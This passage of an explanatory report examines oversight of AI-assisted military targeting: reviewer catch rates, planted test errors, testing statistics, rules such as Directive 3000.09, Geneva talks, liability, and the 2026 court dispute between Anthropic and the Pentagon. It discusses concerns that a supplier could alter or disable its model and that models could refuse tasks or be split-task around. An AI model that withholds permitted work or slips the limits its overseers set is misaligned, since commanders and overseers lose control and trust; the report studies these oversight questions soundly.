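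Holbrook and colleagues suggest two related measures: requiring a period of thought before the AI's advice appears, and showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. In targeting, it would be easier for officers to judge first when identifying objects than when searching for them. An officer can say what an object looks like before seeing the AI's label, but cannot search 700 square kilometres of imagery for every nomination.

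A second team can catch errors the first one misses, but adding it also leads to more refusals. The table applies the earlier rates to the 1,000 nominations, with either team able to refuse a target. In two of the rows, half of the 20 errors cannot be detected from the file the teams share.

| Review | Wrong targets left | Correct targets refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| One team | 4 | 98 |
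| Two independent teams | 0.8 | 186 |
| One team, half of errors invisible in the file | 12 | 98 |
| Two teams with the same file, half of errors invisible | 10.4 | 186 |

When both teams use the same file, the second team nearly doubles the number of good targets refused but removes fewer than two more wrong ones. Giving the second team a different source would help far more than adding people. Its members should perhaps also be people who have worked without the software, because in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had used a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers removed it.

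Nobody can calculate a catch rate without knowing which nominations are wrong. **Planted errors** are false nominations with known faults, added to the queue for this purpose, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the measured rate is 80 per cent, but with so few examples the true rate could plausibly be between about 69 and 91 per cent. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, such as a school still listed under its old military label, which would test whether the reviewer consulted another source. An obvious error, such as a tank in the middle of a lake, would test only whether the reviewer was paying attention. The software would also have to prevent anyone from launching a weapon at a planted target.

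Slower approval helps only if reviewers can use the extra time to check the target. Holbrook's participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but it contained no further clue, and most still deferred to the robot. A ten-minute minimum for 1,000 targets would take 10,000 person-minutes, or about seven people working continuously for 24 hours, which a large headquarters could staff. Because an officer can let ten minutes pass without learning anything, the rule would be more useful if it required a particular check, such as opening a recent image or looking up the address.

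### People also make mistakes, and delay has a cost

Defenders of faster targeting can reply that human judgment is a poor safeguard. Holbrook's participants were often wrong before the robot gave any input. In the Air Force's third planning sprint, fewer than half of the human plans were workable. Letting tired reviewers overrule a better program could increase the number of wrongful attacks.

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favor of their own wrong judgment. More deference to Aegis would have saved those people, whereas more doubt about the Patriot system would have saved three airmen in the shootings of 2003. Neither case supports a general rule about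 whom to trust, but in both the crew had very little time and no good way to find out which answer was right.

Delaying an attack to check the target can also cause deaths. Suppose a staff believes it has found a missile launcher, with a 5 per cent chance that the object is really a lorry carrying four civilians. An immediate attack would cause an average of 0.2 civilian deaths. A ten-minute check that caught 80 per cent of such errors would prevent 0.16 of them. But if there is a 2 per cent chance that the launcher will fire during those ten minutes and kill 20 people, waiting would cause an average of 0.4 deaths. On these numbers, the check is worth making only if the chance of a launch is below 0.8 per cent.

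The law does not reduce the duty to verify a target to a calculation like this, and a staff under attack will rarely know the probabilities. But the example shows why one minimum review time for every target would be a mistake. A headquarters building will still be there in an hour, so checking it again does almost no harm. A launcher that is raising its missile leaves no time for a second team to check. Many targets fall between the two, such as a lorry that may drive away but currently threatens nobody. If it escapes, the force may have to find it again, which is a real setback but less serious than a missile launch. If most targets in a large war are mobile, as Lowrance and colleagues expect, staffs will face that choice constantly and will need to distinguish targets that are about to do harm from those that are only about to leave.

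## Rules, testing and responsibility

Governments have written most of their rules on military AI for weapons that attack by themselves. Software that nominates targets for people to review contributes to far more strikes, but it comes mainly under general law and internal policy. No published rule sets a minimum time for that review or specifies what evidence the reviewer must see.

### What binds whom

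| Rule | Who must follow it | Legal force | Covers software that only nominates targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | All parties to a conflict | Binding | Yes, through the duties of the people who use it |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | The Pentagon and US forces | Internal order, which the Pentagon can change | No |
| British defence AI policy (2022) | The Ministry of Defence | Policy | Only in its general principles |
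| NATO principles of responsible use (2021) | NATO and its members | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | Governments that endorse it | Political commitment | Yes, in general terms |
| UN instrument on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Undecided | Probably not |

Directive 3000.09 is the most detailed of these on approval and testing. It requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve many autonomous weapons, though the deputy secretary can waive this requirement for urgent military need. A drone that searched for the radar by itself would normally need their approval, but a drone that only kept a lock that a pilot had set, or software that only nominated the radar as a target, would not.

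Britain's 2022 policy opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Britain could stop requiring a human to select each target and still claim to follow this policy if it judged an earlier human decision to be appropriate involvement. At the 2025 briefing on the Army's ASGARD system, insiders did not rule out letting the system run without a person if legal and ethical views shifted.

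NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability (which includes the ability to switch a system off) and bias mitigation. They apply equally to a targeting platform and a missile, but they set no minimum performance level, so an ally could call a detector reliable at 60 per cent recall or at 95.

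### The unpublished doctrine of April 2026

The Pentagon has revised its targeting doctrine but has not released it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes a new chapter on the future. The chapter foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

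A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice and the chapter concerns the future. Outsiders cannot easily check the official's account or the doctrine. The doctrine is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018.

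A presidential memorandum in early June gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. That period ended in early September, and no revised directive appears to be public. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them, because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

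The Pentagon's organisation is changing faster than the published rules. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the start of October, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed opening negotiations on binding rules.

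The conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to that. The experts now have two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal status, and they could still recommend a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted a missed opportunity.

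The size of the majority for new rules depends on the forum. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that around 100 countries backed regulation and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. The ICRC says that in October 163 states in the General Assembly's disarmament committee supported a call for negotiations. Both figures are plausible, because only 128 countries have ratified the convention, whereas every UN member can vote in the committee. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December. In 2024 it adopted an earlier resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions.

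None of these votes creates a ban. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a protocol, according to APR's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did for landmines and cluster munitions, but the largest producers could then decline to join.

### A treaty, national rules or existing law

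Someone who activates a weapon that searches for its own targets may not know which object it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC argues that this makes the weapon's effects hard to predict and limit, and so makes the rules protecting civilians hard to follow. It therefore wants a binding treaty that includes its proposed bans and limits. The UN human rights office adds that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals unless states prohibit them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A treaty could reduce the supply of finished weapons and give governments common grounds for prosecuting sellers, but it would not stop a criminal from assembling a drone from civilian parts.

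Governments that prefer existing law can reply that it already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever weapon is used. A ban on a technology might also rule out a weapon that spared civilians better than a pilot could. Their best practical argument is that a ban would be hard to verify. The same drone may track only a target its pilot has chosen, then search for targets by itself after a software update, and an inspector could not tell the difference by looking at the airframe.

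But verification is also difficult under existing law, because an investigator must establish what an attacker knew and could reasonably have done. A specific limit, such as a ban on searching for people in towns, would at least give the investigator a clearer test. The disagreement is partly about whether general duties can still guide behaviour when the decisive choices, about training data and code, come months before an attack.

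National rules can be more detailed than international ones and can change faster. A directive can specify tests, approving officials and deadlines, which a consensus text among 128 countries probably cannot. But a directive binds only one country's forces, and a new minister can rewrite it. The unreleased doctrine shows that a government can change such guidance without telling the public.

These options are compatible, and Britain or the United States could accept a treaty while keeping stricter rules at home. None of the proposals in Geneva would do much about decision support. On the public evidence, people relied on an old record when they approved the strike on Minab, so even a complete ban on autonomous weapons would probably not have applied to it.

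### Legal reviews and operational tests

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Lawyers consider the weapon's normal intended use, whether its users can direct it at a military objective, and whether any treaty bans it.

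Legal reviewers of a drone that searches for targets would need to know how often it mistakes a lorry for a radar, in what terrain and under what limits on its search. Their review therefore depends on test results. They might approve the drone for use at sea but not in a town.

It is less clear whether a targeting platform needs such a review. A program that determines what a force attacks could count as part of a "method of warfare", even though it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense. The Protocol doesn't require states to publish their reviews, so outsiders seldom learn how a government has answered this question.

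Operational testing checks whether typical users can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. Developers may have shown that a model recognises radars in a set of pictures. An operational test would have tired officers use the model with jammed links, missing images and another radar nearby, and measure what the whole staff got right.

### How many clean trials are enough?

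A claim of reliability needs a number of trials as well as a success rate. Suppose a weapon attacks a civilian object with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing no such error in *n* independent trials is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

A system with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 trials without an error. A clean record over 300 trials is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent, but little evidence that it is much lower. At a rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 attacks would include about ten on civilian objects. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to support a claim of fewer than one error in 10,000.

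The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 trials were 30 flights over each of ten sites, and the result depended entirely on the site, testers would have only ten observations. Ten observations without an error are compatible with an error rate of 26 per cent. Simulation can supply thousands of further trials cheaply, but the simulator's flaws affect all of them.

A good test of a targeting platform would use places and objects that the developers had not used in training, and would include some entries known to be wrong. Testers would set the pass mark beforehand, have a comparable staff do the same work without the software, and report missed targets as well as false alarms.

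### New versions and weapons that keep learning

A test result applies to one combination of model, data and setting. Suppose a recognition model identifies 900 of 1,000 test objects correctly and its successor identifies 920. The new version may have corrected 60 errors and introduced 40. If most of the 40 new errors are misidentified ambulances, the new version has a higher overall score but is worse where errors matter most. Testers therefore need to rerun the critical cases one by one as well as compare totals.

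A new data feed can cause errors in unchanged software. If a replacement target database supplied the date of the last edit instead of the date of the last observation, a program that rejects stale entries would start to accept them. Moving to a new theatre can also cause errors, because the terrain, the weather or the share of vehicles that are military may differ.

Most recognition models stop learning once installed, so a force knows that the version it uses is the one it tested. A weapon that adjusted its own weights in use would be harder to certify, because it could change after passing its tests. Drones with different experiences would also become different from one another. They might treat their own mistakes as correct and learn from them, and an enemy could set out decoys to encourage this.

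The directive requires new testing when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. The simplest way to comply is to freeze the weapon's software before each mission, send its recordings to a central team, retrain there and test the result before release. This delays updates, and if the enemy changes its camouflage every week and retesting takes two weeks, the approved version will always be out of date. Engineers can reduce the risk of a shorter test by keeping some limits outside the part that learns. For example, a separate program can enforce the boundary of the search area, and it would not need to change when the recognition model did.

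### The test office after 2025

Congress created the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that somebody other than the service buying a weapon would judge its tests. The services run most tests, while the office approves the plans for major programmes, analyses the results and reports to Congress. In a May 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader) and end its contractor support. He described some of the office's work as redundant.

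The services may be able to do some of this work, but they want their programmes to succeed. Software also gives an independent office more to examine, because a missile design may stay fixed for years while a model changes every few weeks. With half the staff, the office can review fewer results or review them less closely.

There also appears to be no public audit of how accurately Maven identifies targets. The Pentagon inspector general's 2026 evaluation covered the civilian-harm programme rather than the software. An auditor could publish useful figures, such as the share of fielded versions that passed an independent test before use, without revealing which objects a model identifies least accurately.

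### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Published rules are sparse and most tests are secret, so a supplier's contract can become one of the few outside limits on how a military uses AI. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, went to court over such limits.

According to Anthropic's account in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government and demanded "all lawful uses" that September. Anthropic says it agreed to drop all restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

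The government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A California federal court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that President Trump and Hegseth also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even for non-military work. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

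Officials argue that a supplier must not be able to restrict a lawful military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that Anthropic might disable its software, a concern he based on the company's ability to alter the model and on an episode in which one of its executives questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the later ruling at length, adds that Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding and denied having any remote "kill switch". The America First Policy Institute argued in a brief supporting the government that a vendor who can withhold a critical technology, or set conditions on its use, creates an operational risk even without intending sabotage.

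Anthropic says that it stated its limits openly in a contract negotiation and that the government punished it for its views on AI safety. The department could have ended the disagreement by declining to sign and buying another model, without applying a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

The courts reached different results because the Pentagon used two statutes. One concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system, and the California court set aside the designation under that law on 27 August, calling the government's record "slim". The other covers "any person" who might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The federal appeals court in Washington had already declined to suspend the designation under that second law while it heard the case. It weighed financial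 harm to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the law does not require a bad motive. It found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of the company's advocacy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law did not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of stated restrictions. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

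Her point about the next supplier matters most for oversight, because it concerns every company that might want to set a limit. The majority's answer to the immediate military problem is also reasonable, since a commander needs to know in advance what a program will refuse to do. An openly stated restriction gives the commander some of that knowledge, but less if the supplier can change the model's behaviour in the next version.

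Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October and the government opposed it on 18 November. As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own work and from work contractors do for it, but the ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

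Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that the company's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. Those prohibitions are much broader than the two restrictions Anthropic says it kept. He may have been describing the company's standard terms rather than its final offer.

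### What a supplier can enforce

Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Defense Department officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by that month. Replacing the language model in a targeting platform is a large enough change to call for retesting, but the department has not published before-and-after results. The new suppliers still face the difficulty of enforcing a limit on a network they cannot freely inspect.

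A contract gives a supplier the right to complain or withdraw if it learns of a breach, but it may never learn of one on a classified network. According to media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president. If those reports are right, Anthropic was asking another contractor how its own model had been used.

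Training a model to refuse certain requests works without a connection to the supplier, but it is imprecise. A model asked to compare two photographs of a lorry cannot determine whether the answer will go to a traffic survey or a missile crew. Staff could also split a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. The appeals court nevertheless treated training as a source of risk even if the supplier has no access after installation, because the Pentagon needs new versions and the supplier shapes each one. A force that refuses updates keeps a model whose behaviour it knows, but that model becomes outdated.

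OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts bar the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", for mass domestic surveillance or for high-stakes automated decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes these limits from a statement the company published in July. As written, they resemble Anthropic's. How much they restrict in practice depends on who decides whether a use counts as "directing" a weapon, and on whether OpenAI can see that use. For example, under a narrow definition, a program that ranks 1,000 targets for human approval does not direct a weapon.

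Limits on large language models would also miss many weapons. In *The LLM Mirage* (2026), Gupta and Reddie point out that Ukraine uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, and runs them on the same type of cheap Nvidia module that investigators found in the Russian Molniya drones. They propose defining the weaponisation of AI by intent and demonstrated capability instead of computing power. Their definition would cover decision support, because it includes systems that materially facilitate harm. It may be too broad, since it could also include a good digital map. Their suggestion to measure capability with regularly updated tests is more immediately useful.

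### Who answers for a wrongful strike

A commander can be criminally liable for ordering an unlawful attack, or for failing to prevent one that they knew or had reason to know their subordinates would carry out. An honest and reasonable mistake is usually not a war crime. Whether a mistake is reasonable may depend on what the commander knew about the software. An officer who had seen that a model confuses cranes with radars, or who ignored a warning that an entry was old, would have a weaker defence than one who had not been told about the problem.

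The operator or analyst is the easiest person to identify, because a log records who pressed "accept". That person may have had only seconds to decide and no access to the underlying record. Soldiers must refuse plainly unlawful orders, but a wrong label on a screen does not make an attack look unlawful. Disciplining only that person would leave the database and the schedule unchanged.

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whichever individual made the error. This helps when many people contributed to a failure, because a victim need not prove which of them was at fault. Enforcement is weak, however, because international courts generally need the state's consent to hear a case, and American law excludes claims arising from combat by US forces in wartime. The US government may offer condolence payments without admitting liability, and it has not formally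 accepted responsibility in the Minab case.

A company answers mostly to its customer. The Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* can also protect American contractors from claims over a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of. This defence would be difficult to apply to software that changes monthly, because a court would have to decide which version the government had approved.

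Palantir places responsibility with its military customers. After Minab, it said it was not responsible for the data in its platform or for finding flaws in the intelligence. This division is fair for an entry that a government analyst got wrong before it reached the platform. It would be less convincing if a company knew that users wrongly expected its product to perform a check and did not correct them. No public evidence shows that Palantir did this.

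Whoever has the power to correct a fault could be held responsible for it. According to the public account of Minab, an intelligence agency controlled the old entry, the department controlled the separate systems that kept a warning from reaching target staff, and commanders controlled the schedule. Naming an official responsible for each of these before a war would make it harder for everyone to blame someone else afterwards.

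### Congress

Congress has so far mostly required the Pentagon to provide information. The defence law for 2024 requires it to notify the defence committees within 30 days of a change to Directive 3000.09, and the law for 2025 requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A separate provision requires a yearly report on civilian casualties from US operations. The information given to Congress may not reach the public, and these requirements give Congress no veto over a strike or a policy.

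Proposals to require human control have been worded most clearly for nuclear weapons. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2023 would have barred funding for any automated system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. Congress did not pass it that session, but a later defence law states a policy of keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. Conventional targeting is harder to legislate for, because a rule that required "a human decision" would still permit 1,000 approvals in a day.

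The bills to compel release of the Minab findings would affect decision support more directly, because the findings would show where the checks failed. How much they showed would depend on how much the Pentagon could withhold as classified. A Senate bill would require large Pentagon AI suppliers to report incidents, according to The Vanguard USA. For targeting software, that reporting would be limited by what suppliers can see, unless the department had to tell them when their product contributed to an error. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

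### What people in nine countries accept

Voters seem to make a distinction similar to the one in the rules. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images of supply routes to running a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

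Support was higher for non-lethal uses than for lethal ones, and it fell as automation rose. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country. Across all six uses, the best predictor of support was a belief that AI benefits society, followed by a hawkish view of military force. A principled objection to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for the autonomous system.

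Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that some people regard dangerous technology as a strategic necessity. Some respondents may also give high ratings regardless of the question, which would produce the same pattern.

Each combination of lethality and automation appeared in only one scenario, so the differences in responses may partly reflect the examples chosen. Recommending evacuation routes, for instance, sounds humanitarian as well as non-lethal. Ipsos conducted the survey in January 2026, before the strikes on Iran and the public break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. The scenario closest to Maven used AI "to identify potential targets for future air strikes". It did not include an error rate or how long anyone would check each target, so the survey did not measure whether people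 would accept an 86-second review.
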